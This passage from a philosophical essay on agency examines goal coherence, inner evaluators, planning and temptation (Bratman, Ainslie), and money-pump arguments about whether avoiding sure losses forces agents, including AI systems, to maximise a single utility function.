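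Shea accepts that more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals promote some coherence, presumably because a system that foresees the effects of an action can notice when it would interfere with another goal. But they also create more ways for a system to undermine its own goals. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat step by step, until it can see people shivering and buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. The original thermostat had one setting and nothing to conflict with it, but the improved one has to keep people warm and also keep the bills down. It might cancel a fuel delivery at noon to save money, then order an emergency delivery at one o'clock for twice the price. Each decision could be the best way to achieve the goal it served at the time. The number of pairs of goals that can conflict grows quickly, from one pair with two goals to 45 pairs with ten.

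Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants to eat but also to keep their friends' respect. A guest who holds back for half an hour and then eats everything loses their respect despite having gone hungry. To avoid this, the guest needs some mechanism that trades off the two goals in a relatively stable way. Shea argues that without one, a system will be worse at achieving any of its goals, however well it calculates at each moment.

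Shea concludes that agency has more than one dimension. A system is more of an agent if it has more sophisticated means of representing and pursuing goals, or of stopping those goals from undermining one another. Biologists already require this coherence when they treat an organism as a rational agent, as in Okasha's account of unity of purpose. Engineers who want to build AI agents will have to provide it through design or training, and researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' choices are.

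None of this requires a central evaluator. Shea asks for mechanisms that have a certain effect, and very different mechanisms could have it. The guest might weigh each helping against the social disapproval it would bring, using a common scale. They might instead follow a rule of one plate per party, or feel so embarrassed in company that they lose their appetite. In the last two cases, the guest behaves consistently without comparing the two goals. Because Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, a guest who sometimes lapses is still an agent. Shea regards a good deal of incoherence as normal in people.

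The argument is less helpful for recognising incoherence. Someone who eats little on Friday and overeats on Saturday may be undermining themselves, or may care less about what Saturday's friends think. To tell the difference, an observer has to decide which occasions count as alike, and Shea deliberately defines coherence loosely.

### Where the regress of inner evaluators ends

It may still seem that some part of the system has to do the evaluating. If the guest chooses by consulting an inner evaluator, we have to explain how that evaluator reaches a verdict, and if it consults an evaluator of its own, the explanation never ends. The encyclopedia describes a similar regress about internal representations, which seem to need a little person in the head (a "homunculus") to read them. Behaviourists hoped to avoid that regress by doing without representations.

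Dennett's solution, in *Brainstorms* (1978), was to allow the little people but make them less clever at each level. Dennett (2008) recalls the method in *Competition in the brain*. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English first divides the task among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of these into simpler ones, until the simplest need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. The philosopher William Lycan made the related point that a state that serves as the machinery for one function may itself be a function that lower-level machinery carries out.

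In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposes to build a mind from many small parts, each of them mindless. He calls the parts "agents", although none of them is an agent in the ordinary sense. The idea came partly from building a robot to stack children's blocks. In a passage that Singh quotes in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that it took several years to develop Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other little programs for the part called Builder.

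Minsky's section *Conflict* describes a child at play. Builder and its opponent Wrecker, which knocks towers down, both work under Play-with-Blocks. Play-with-Blocks competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, and Play, which is above all three, competes with Eat and Sleep. No part judges between Builder and Wrecker. If they obstruct each other for long, they weaken Play-with-Blocks, which then becomes less able to suppress its rivals. The lecture slides *The Society of Mind* (Muco, 2015) present this as Minsky's principle of noncompromise, under which other parts take control unless a part's subordinates settle their conflict soon.

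We can use invented numbers to trace such a choice down to the lowest level. Suppose there are no dolls or toy animals in the room, so Play is only as strong as Play-with-Blocks.

1. The child stops playing and goes to eat. An observer would say that the child now prefers eating.
2. Play and Eat each have a strength, and the stronger one controls the body. Eat's strength is 5. Play's starts at 7 and falls by 1 for every minute that Builder and Wrecker obstruct each other, so after three minutes it is 4.
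3. A comparator finds the larger number. In binary notation, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. The comparator checks the digits from the left until it reaches a place where they differ. In the third place, Eat has a 1 and Play has a 0, so Eat takes over.
4. To detect this difference, the comparator needs only a wire with two switches. A 1 from Eat closes the first switch, and a 1 from Play opens the second. Current gets through only if Eat has a 1 and Play has a 0.
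5. Each switch moves because an electromagnet pulls on a strip of metal.

The switches do not judge whether food is better than blocks, so the regress ends after a few steps. The example still contains a common scale, because the comparator takes both strengths as numbers of the same kind. But a designer could remove the scale by wiring a hunger sensor to switch off play whenever it is active.

An artefact built this way still depends on an evaluator, because somebody decided that Play should lose one point a minute. Decomposition explains what a chooser can consist of, but not how the parts came to be arranged so that a hungry child eats. Okasha attributes that arrangement in organisms to natural selection. Decomposition also doesn't explain a single subject, because nothing in this circuit could reconsider whether Play should lose strength so quickly.

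Dennett now regrets describing the mind as an orderly committee. A computer supplies power evenly to all its circuits, so none of them has to compete for it. But he thinks neurons do compete for energy and raw materials, and do better by gaining influence in their networks. On this view, his original account stopped the regress a step too early. This competition does not require an evaluator inside each neuron. Dennett compares neurons to yeast cells, and we can explain how yeast feeds without an inner evaluator. He offers no experimental evidence for his new view. If he is right, coherence is harder to explain in an animal than in a computer, because the animal's parts have needs of their own.

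### Does having a goal depend on who is looking?

The story of the child depends on assumptions about where the child ends and what it is trying to do. Abel and colleagues argue that every system's agency, like the thermostat's, depends on the observer's prior choices. They call these choices a reference frame. It includes a boundary, a set of variables for tracing causes, a test of which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For instance, an observer may draw the boundary of a person using a stick at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Moving the boundary can also turn one divided agent into two undivided ones, as when an observer treats each hemisphere of a split-brain patient as a separate agent.

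One argument about goals uses a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring from a system's behaviour what it is trying to maximise. A reward function that gives every outcome a value of zero fits any behaviour, because if all outcomes are worth the same, no action is a mistake. The observer therefore has to add a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to infer a goal from the behaviour.

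Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. A passenger reading on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. An observer has to choose the frame, but doesn't choose the passenger's speed within it. Dennett likewise argues that an observer who adopts the intentional stance does not decide whether it succeeds. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains what a system does.

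Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as more directed towards a goal the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal as well as possible. In a maze without cheese, this measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard think that technical changes could fix such cases, but that how finely to describe a goal is a deeper problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three descriptions predict the same run.

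Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to look at a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tell which task the network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They infer that the networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can achieve the same result.

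This experiment is weak evidence against realism. The networks only classified data points, so it is doubtful that they had goals. A functionalist would also expect the result, because if a goal is a state with a certain role in choosing, it can take a different physical form in each system, just as pain can in humans and Martians. To find the goal, a researcher has to study the system while it is choosing, not just read its weights.

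A realist can answer the problem about describing goals in a similar way. Several goals may fit everything a mouse has done so far but predict different behaviour in new conditions. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another food, feed the mouse beforehand, or alter its internal state, and see whether it goes somewhere else. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that track progress through a task, and take it to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But a realist could say that a state which tracks progress towards an outcome and guides the next step represents the outcome well enough.

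Some functionalists also reply to the worry that observers bring their own standards of rationality to the behaviour they interpret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare those standards to Boyle's law, which describes how gases behave under ideal conditions. The law is an idealisation, but it is still a claim about gases, not about the people who study them.

Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that even Shea's realism can settle precisely what an internal state represents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. If Egan is right, realists may have to concede that there is no final answer to whether the mouse wants cheese or just something to eat. But whichever description we choose, the mouse will starve if it keeps setting out for the cheese and turning back halfway for fear of a cat.

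## Plans, temptation and agreement between earlier and later selves

A mouse that sets out for the cheese and turns back halfway has a problem that people often solve by planning. Someone who decides on Monday to revise for an exam on Thursday evening need not weigh revision against the cinema every hour until then. But the decision helps only if they still treat it as their own on Thursday. Korsgaard holds that people make themselves one agent over time by carrying out projects like this. The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that much of this unity comes from planning, but starts from a single person who makes the plans. The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from a succession of motives for different things, and tries to show how they could come to agree.

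### What plans do

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to spend August in Rome and also want to spend it at home, but they cannot sensibly intend both. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses the example of a law student to show how the different functions of plans fit together. Once she has decided to get a law degree, she stops comparing law with medicine unless something important changes. The plan also gives her problems to solve, such as how to pay the fees, and rules out conflicting options, such as a job abroad that starts in September. She can leave the choice between criminal law and tort law until later, because plans usually start out incomplete.

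Bratman first defended these habits by arguing that people have limited time and attention and can't keep reconsidering everything. The philosopher Elijah Millgram explains in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* that this defence has a gap. If the student can see that reconsidering today would improve her choice, sticking to the plan looks like mere plan-worship. Bratman therefore added that coherent and stable plans are part of governing one's own life. He told Stanford News (2018) that fitting plans together is part of thinking in a unified way about what one is doing.

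Some plans are about how to deliberate. A manager may have a policy of not counting personal dislike as a reason when she assesses her staff, even if she still feels it. Bratman thinks that such policies express her own standpoint. They last for years and connect her earlier decisions with her later ones, and on a view that goes back to John Locke, psychological connections of this kind make someone the same person over time. On this account, there is no separate inner self that controls the policies.

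Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, objects that what holds a thing together does not necessarily speak for it; the police, for example, may hold a state together without speaking in its name. Bratman therefore needs a further argument, and Millgram finds none. Millgram also argues that children copy their policies from parents, friends and television, so the policies will probably conflict. A child who sorts them out seems to have a standpoint before having the policies that are supposed to make it up.

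The second objection is less serious, because sorting can be piecemeal. A girl who has promised to feed a neighbour's cat on Saturday can see that a trip to the seaside won't fit. She has to remember the promise and notice the clash, but she doesn't need a settled view about which of her policies are really hers. This modest kind of planning can begin before there is much unity, and can help to increase it.

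Planning can also unify people whose preferences are incomplete. Bratman borrows a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and cannot rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay and then, having learned nothing new, decides to go. Each decision agrees with something he values, but Bratman thinks he governs his life less well over time than if he had kept to the first. Keeping to it would have given his conduct a direction that his preferences could not supply. Bratman assumes that the same man makes both decisions, so his theory explains how a person comes to govern a stretch of their life but leaves open how a person comes to exist.

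### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes closer

Temptation is a different problem, because the tempted person does have a ranking but it changes. In one of Bratman's examples, someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. They know that at the party they will think it better to drink more, and will regret it afterwards if they do.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, traces such reversals to the way people and other animals value delayed rewards. According to the formula he uses,

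V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the reward's present value, A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures the chooser's impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day and the choice is between 60 now and 100 a day later. Seen from one day ahead, the smaller reward is worth 60/2 = 30 and the larger is worth 100/3 = 33.3, so the person prefers the larger. When the moment comes, the smaller is worth 60 and the larger 100/2 = 50, so the person takes the smaller.

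The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If rewards instead lost half their value with each day of delay, the smaller reward would be worth more both the day before (30 against 25) and at the time (60 against 50). Someone who discounted this way would be impatient but would never change their mind, so they would have no use for resolutions.

Ainslie concludes that a person resembles a succession of selves who share some goals and not others. A drinker wants to get drunk on Saturday night but on every other day wants to be someone who stays sober. Several economists have explained self-control by dividing the mind into a farsighted "planner" and a shortsighted "doer". Ainslie objects that these models leave it unclear why the doer obeys the planner. He wants to explain how a person resists a temptation that is in full view, using only the rewards the person is already weighing.

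### Today's choice as a precedent

His explanation is that people can make a whole series of choices at once. Suppose the same choice will come up four times, three days apart. The smaller rewards then arrive after 0, 3, 6 and 9 days and the larger ones after 1, 4, 7 and 10. The present values of each set at the time of the first choice add up to the following totals.

| Course of action | Present value |
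|---|---|
| Take 60 every time | 60 + 15 + 8.6 + 6 = 89.6 |
| Take 100 every time | 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 91.6 |
| Take 60 today and 100 every time after that | 60 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 101.6 |

If the person must take the same option each time, the larger reward wins again. The immediate 60 is still worth 10 more than its rival, but the three later pairs favour the larger reward by about 12 in total. No new motive has entered, and k has not changed. (With only three choices the smaller reward would still win, by 83.6 to 82.5.)

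The last row shows why resolutions still fail. The best option is to give in just this once and resist from then on, but the person will find the same option best next time. Ainslie recognises this problem and holds that restraint works only if people treat today's choice as evidence of how they will choose later.

Suppose that the person will either hold out on all three later occasions or give in on all of them. Giving in today gains 10 and later restraint is worth 12, so holding out today is worthwhile only if the person believes it raises the chance of later restraint by more than 83 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, a rise of about 44 points would be enough. A precedent therefore gives more reason to hold out when the series is long, as it is for someone trying to give up drink for good.

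Ainslie compares this with the way nations avoid using nuclear weapons. No government above them enforces the rule, but each fears that one use would lead to others. Within a person nobody retaliates, but a recovering alcoholic who takes a drink loses confidence that she will stay sober, and with it much of her reason for resisting the next one. Ainslie calls the result "a will without an organ".

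A thought experiment by Ainslie's colleague John Monterosso supports the idea. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, resisting seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. Resisting makes sense only while her future is in doubt, so Ainslie infers that the cigarette matters as a precedent. On his account, giving in now will make it harder to resist tomorrow, because she will remember having done so. This gives her a reason to abstain that she might lack if her choice only revealed what she would do later.

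### Experiments on bundled choices

Researchers call it "bundling" when a person treats several choices as one. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) tested it on 252 people in the United States, who made hypothetical choices online between $500 now and $1,000 later. They adjusted the delay until each person found the two about equally attractive. In other rounds they split the same totals into three or nine instalments, and a single choice fixed the whole series. After excluding 30 people who failed attention checks, they found that the average delay people would accept for the larger amount was 266 days with a single payment, 443 days per instalment with three and 715 days per instalment with nine.

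On average, these delays were close to those predicted by adding up hyperbolic values, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to establish a match. Participants also could not make an exception by taking the early money once and then switching. The study shows that bundles make people more patient, but it did not test whether people bundle their own free choices.

An earlier experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, which Ainslie describes, came closer to testing that. Some students made five separate choices between a smaller and a larger sum, several days apart. Others had to make all five choices at once, and more of them chose the larger sums. A third group chose separately, but the experimenters told them that their first choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This group was more patient than the first and less patient than the second. The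 pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with slices of pizza, though Stein and Madden note that the suggestion had a statistically significant effect only with pizza. In a later study, the suggestion made smokers more patient but had no such effect on non-smokers, and that study had only 30 smokers, divided among three conditions.

Simply knowing that similar choices lie ahead can have the opposite effect. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free rental of either a serious film or a light one. Of the students who expected only one choice, 57.5 per cent picked a light film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected another choice the following week. Khan and Dhar argue that people feel less guilty about indulging themselves now if they believe they will choose better next time. In another of their experiments, people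 overestimated how virtuously they would act.

These students seem to have followed the last row of the table. That is compatible with Ainslie's theory, in which bundling depends on believing that today's choice predicts later ones, and few people would believe that about choosing a film. But it means that people with foresight don't automatically bundle their choices. Ainslie admits that direct evidence for his account is hard to get, and that its best support may be its simplicity. He also points out that most smokers eventually quit for good, while only about 5 per cent of dieters keep the weight off. Smokers can draw a clear line at no cigarettes, but everyone has to eat, so a dieter can always find an exception. This comparison gives his theory some support, though hunger also differs from a craving for nicotine in other ways.

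### Does bundling need someone to survey the series?

Adding up the rewards in a series does not require a sophisticated mind. Ainslie and Monterosso let rats choose between a smaller, earlier amount of sugar water and a larger, later one. The rats chose the larger amount more often when one choice determined what they got on the next three trials. But the experimenters had bundled those trials for them. To bundle free choices, a chooser must recognise today's choice as one of a set of similar choices, remember how earlier ones went and adjust its expectations. Ainslie thinks that probably only humans can do this.

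His theory assumes some unity at the moment of choice. The drinker at the party must have the whole series in mind and compare the totals on what is effectively a common scale. The theory also assumes that Saturday's self gives some value to Sunday's health, which is natural if both selves belong to one organism but much less so if they are strangers. It does not assume a judge who lasts from one day to the next. Even the decision about whether New Year's Eve counts as an exception falls to the person who wants the drink, and the only check on them is whether they will believe the excuse in the morning. If the arrangement holds, the person's choices over the years come to roughly fit a single ranking, even though no such ranking produced them.

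Bratman objects that earlier and later selves cannot strike a bargain, because by the evening the self who made the morning's resolution is gone and can't respond if the drinker breaks it. This is a stronger objection to the word "bargain" than to the mechanism, since the drinker is restrained by the effect on tomorrow and not by an obligation to the earlier self.

Bratman's own account of willpower gives the resolution more importance. People often keep a resolution by not reopening the question, but he and Ainslie agree that they sometimes reopen it and still hold out. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) asks why the ranking a person has at the moment of action should always decide what is rational. He later answers that people who govern their lives over time care about doing so. At the party, this concern gives weight to the morning's resolution and may lead them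 to judge once again that they should keep it.

Bratman accepts that people need not always do what they planned. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone earns a large reward just for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin, and collects it before the time comes to drink. Drinking it would then bring only sickness and regret, whereas the person who stops at one glass at the party will later be glad. Bratman thinks this difference in how people will look back on their choice explains why self-government favours stopping at one glass but not drinking the toxin.

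Millgram doubts that many people care about governing themselves as much as this requires. He says they long for passions they can't control, have children, and use their phones to rearrange lunch at the last minute. Bratman allows that other concerns sometimes outweigh this one. In the example with 60 and 100, it would have to add more than 10 to the value of waiting. Ainslie better explains where that extra value could come from, namely the later rewards at stake. Bratman's account is more useful for explaining why someone who holds out is acting on their own judgement and not just losing a fight with themselves.

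### Lives that change course

Both theories treat lasting agreement between earlier and later selves as an achievement. Millgram thinks that in human life this agreement often should not last. People specialise in one social role after another, and each role has its own standards and criteria for what counts as a good reason. The policies that guide someone as a philosopher may be useless to them as a journalist. Millgram therefore calls human agency "segmented". Each segment has its own backbone of policies, and no overarching policy joins one backbone to the next.

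His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to trust his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. The Nazis dismiss him. His supervisor tells him that things will get better, and the rumours about arrested Jews are certainly outlandish. Every one of his policies favours staying. If he drops them all and flees, he seems to be thinking for himself as clearly as anyone ever does, yet his decision is based on none of his policies. If only decisions based on a person's policies count as their own, it is hard to see how this one can be his.

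A planning theorist can reply that plans can be revised and come in levels. Bratman's law student can switch from criminal law to tort law while keeping her plan to get a degree, and the professor may keep some broader plan, such as protecting his family. Bratman also denies that self-government requires rigidity, and accepts that a new project sometimes replaces one that has collapsed. Millgram answers that nobody can have a worthwhile policy for circumstances they could not have imagined, and that a policy vague enough to cover everything would give no guidance.

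The reply works for the student but less well for the professor, who may never have planned to stay alive. He simply wants to, and that wish can carry him from one set of policies to the next. Bratman can accept this because he offers his theory as a model of one way to be self-governing, not necessarily the only one. But accepting it means that planning is a powerful way to unify a life, but that acting over time doesn't require it.

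Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, also questions whether staying on course has to serve a goal. He regards persistence despite disturbances as central to agency, but he describes a politician who remains committed to serving constituents and party for decades by regularly replacing both goals and principles. Millgram argues that serving the constituents is not itself a goal, because a goal is a finish line and nobody ever finishes serving constituents, especially as the politician's idea of what it involves keeps changing.

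This depends on a narrow meaning of "goal". A thermostat set to 20 degrees never finishes either, and staying healthy is a goal with no end point. The changing idea of service is more of a problem for anyone who thinks persistence requires a fixed ranking. The politician may rank the same two policies one way this year and the opposite way in five years, and still be pursuing the same goal by any ordinary standard.

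Millgram concludes that no way of organising an agent works everywhere. Planning suits people with savings and reliable institutions. It does little for someone so poor that every small unexpected bill upsets the plan, or for someone living in a failed state. An agent that does more of whatever has been going well may cope better in those conditions, because it can find new goals when the old ones become pointless. But if it tries heroin, it may keep taking it and never do anything else.

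## Whether avoiding sure losses forces a single utility function

Millgram's politician can reverse a ranking over five years without losing anything. But if someone's preferences form a circle at a single time, other people can charge them for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Some decision theorists conclude that a rational agent must have one consistent ranking. Some writers on AI go further and predict that any system good enough at avoiding losses will end up maximising one utility function. The argument is strong against circular preferences but much weaker against preferences with gaps, where the agent doesn't rank some options against each other.

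### Paying to stand still

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges she has her original offer back and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the process. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

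She can escape this one by looking ahead. If she knows the dean will offer exactly these three exchanges, she can see that she would accept the last. Accepting the second would therefore take her back to the full professorship at a total cost of $60, and she would rather stop at the assistant professorship. She pays $20 once and gets a job she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the dean announces these offers in advance.

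1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and the offers end there.
2. If she refuses, she can have the associate professorship free, and the offers end there.
3. If she refuses that too, she can have the assistant professorship free. If she also refuses this, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant professorship because she prefers it to the full one. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one. At the first offer she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and she prefers the latter. So she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing.

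An agent with circular preferences could resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came, she would have to choose against what she then preferred, all things considered. If the resolution changed what she preferred, she would avoid the sure loss by giving up her circular preferences, which is what Gustafsson thinks she should do anyway.

She might instead deny that her preferences form a circle, by saying that getting the full professorship when the alternative is the associate one is a different outcome from getting it when the alternative is the assistant one. Gustafsson rules this out by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. The argument therefore depends partly on a judgement about what people can reasonably care about.

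Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that exploitation is only a symptom of the problem with circular preferences. If the dean put all three contracts on the desk and let her pick one for free, she would still prefer another to whichever she picked. Gustafsson agrees that her rationality doesn't depend on whether she ever meets a dean who would exploit her. But meeting one matters a great deal to whether losses could produce a consistent ranking, because a creature with circular preferences that never meets an exploiter loses no money and so is under no pressure of this kind to change.

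### Gaps are different from ties

Avoiding circular preferences does not guarantee a complete ranking. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tests whether they are indifferent by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. But adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the person choosing between the egg and the album as undecided as before. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it makes the person's preferences incomplete.

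The dean's scheme does not work on gaps in preferences, because it needs a preference at every step. The academic pays because she wants each new contract more than the one she has. The owner of the egg does not want the album more than the egg, so they can keep the egg.

They could still end up a dollar poorer by trading carelessly, if they swapped the egg for the album and later swapped the album for an egg with a dollar less. Their preferences permit both swaps, since there is a gap each time. Decision theorists call such a strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. However, their preferences don't require them to make either swap.

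Thornley complains that writers on AI have overlooked this gap in the argument for more than a decade. They cite "coherence theorems" according to which an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none with that result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and does not concern losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it also assumes complete preferences. Even Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness, so the argument depends largely on whether anyone can build a money pump against agents with incomplete preferences.

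### Many utility functions instead of one

Incomplete preferences can be just as orderly as complete ones. The 2002 draft of *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They suggested in 1944 that a theory without it would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but never published the details.

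Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept three of the usual conditions on preferences over lotteries.

- **Transitivity**, as before.
- **Independence.** If someone likes X at least as much as Y, they also like a 30 per cent chance of X at least as much as a 30 per cent chance of Y, when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
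- **Continuity.** If someone likes each lottery in one series at least as much as its counterpart in another, and both series get closer and closer to some final lottery, they also like the first final lottery at least as much as the second.

For any finite list of prizes, and for many infinite ones, preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U,

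where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X according to the function u. If U has only one member, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If it has several, X is better than Y when no function puts X lower and at least one puts it higher. When the functions disagree, there is a gap.

Suppose two functions represent the preferences of the person with the egg. One gives the egg 6 and the album 4, and the other gives the egg 4 and the album 6. If a dollar adds 0.01 on both, both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone. But only the first ranks the egg with a dollar above the album, so the person still prefers neither of those two options to the other.

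Suppose both functions give a painting a utility of 4.5. The person cannot rank the painting against the egg or the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so they must prefer the coin toss to the painting. Their preferences therefore constrain their choices between gambles, even though they have no single utility function.

### Committees and markets

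Each function in the set could belong to a different person. The AI researcher John Wentworth develops this idea in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Suppose a committee of two owns one pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. They accept an exchange only if neither of them loses by it. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, so in effect it prefers whichever of the two it already has.

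No single utility function describes this behaviour, and no dean can exploit it, since going round a cycle would require some member to accept a loss. Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension, which is two here.

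Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders exchange only when both sides agree, so nobody can make an easy profit from the market as a whole. But its behaviour depends on its history. If early trades enrich the bakers, the market will later hold more flour than if they had enriched the tailors, even at the same prices. The market has no preference between these two distributions of wealth, because the traders will never spontaneously redistribute their money, so it generally has no utility function of its own (economists say it has no representative agent).

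The committee describes preferences, and it fits any preferences without circles, whatever produces them. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that people contain many competing subagents who negotiate over what to do, although Wentworth thinks it does. Someone torn between an egg and an album need not have an egg-lover and an album-lover in their head. Inferring subagents from the committee description is the same mistake as inferring from a person's utility function that some quantity in the brain corresponds to it.

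### How a contract can fill the gaps

The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that such committees lose something after all. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) is a version of their conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out the argument using themselves as the committee.

John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto any exchange of one topping for another. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy. David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

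Suppose John and David have a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy, and will then get one offer to swap. If they start with mushroom, they will be offered anchovy, which John will veto. If they start with anchovy, they will be offered pepperoni, which David will veto. So they will always keep what they start with.

But John and David could sign a contract before they know which pizza they will get. John promises always to allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy. David promises to roll a die and allow the swap from anchovy to pepperoni a third of the time. All the mushroom then becomes anchovy, and a third of the original anchovy becomes pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, because it loses 1/4 (a third of 3/4) to pepperoni and gains 1/4 from mushroom.

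| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1/4 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1/4 |

The contract replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. If each assigns utility 2 to his favourite, 1 to his second choice and 0 to his last, John's expected utility rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and David's from 1.5 to 1.75. The vetoes protected them from exploitation but also made both miss a gain.

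The contract also adds to their joint ranking, which now puts anchovy above mushroom. If David's die roll requires him to allow the swap, they also put pepperoni above anchovy, which completes the ranking. If it doesn't, they still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but both are above mushroom, so a utility function can represent the ranking by giving pepperoni and anchovy the same number.

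Wentworth and Lorell generalise the method. They look for three options A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either. They then let it swap A for C with one probability and C for B with another, choosing the probabilities so that C stays as common as before and some A becomes B. They repeat this until no such trio remains.

At that point, having no preference between two options is equivalent to a tie. If the system has no preference between A and C or between C and B, it has none between A and B either, because otherwise the three would form another trio. The options therefore fall into ordered groups, with no preferences within a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

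### When the contract is worth signing

John and David need similar beliefs about which pizza they will get. Suppose John thinks that mushroom and anchovy are equally likely, while David thinks that the chance of mushroom is one in ten. With the utilities above, John wants David to allow John's swap at least half as often as John allows David's, but David will agree to at most two-ninths as often. No contract of this form satisfies both, though they might find another kind, such as a bet on which pizza they will get.

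They also need a way to enforce the contract. Both gain by signing it, but once the pizza arrives, any swap makes one of them worse off. If it is mushroom, John has to accept anchovy, his least favourite. If it is anchovy and the die roll requires a swap, David has to give up his favourite for pepperoni. Whoever is made worse off will then want his veto back. In a market, courts can enforce contracts, but it is less clear what would enforce them among the parts of a person.

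Given this pattern, one can also doubt whether a single agent with gaps in its preferences would have to prefer the contract. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of outcomes it prefers. The contract does this by replacing a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent may decline to rank a gamble lower if it is guaranteed not to lead to a worse outcome. Keeping the original pizza meets this condition, because every swap is between two pizzas that the agent cannot rank. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. Dubra and colleagues' theorem supports the same verdict, since both utility functions give the contract a higher expected utility.

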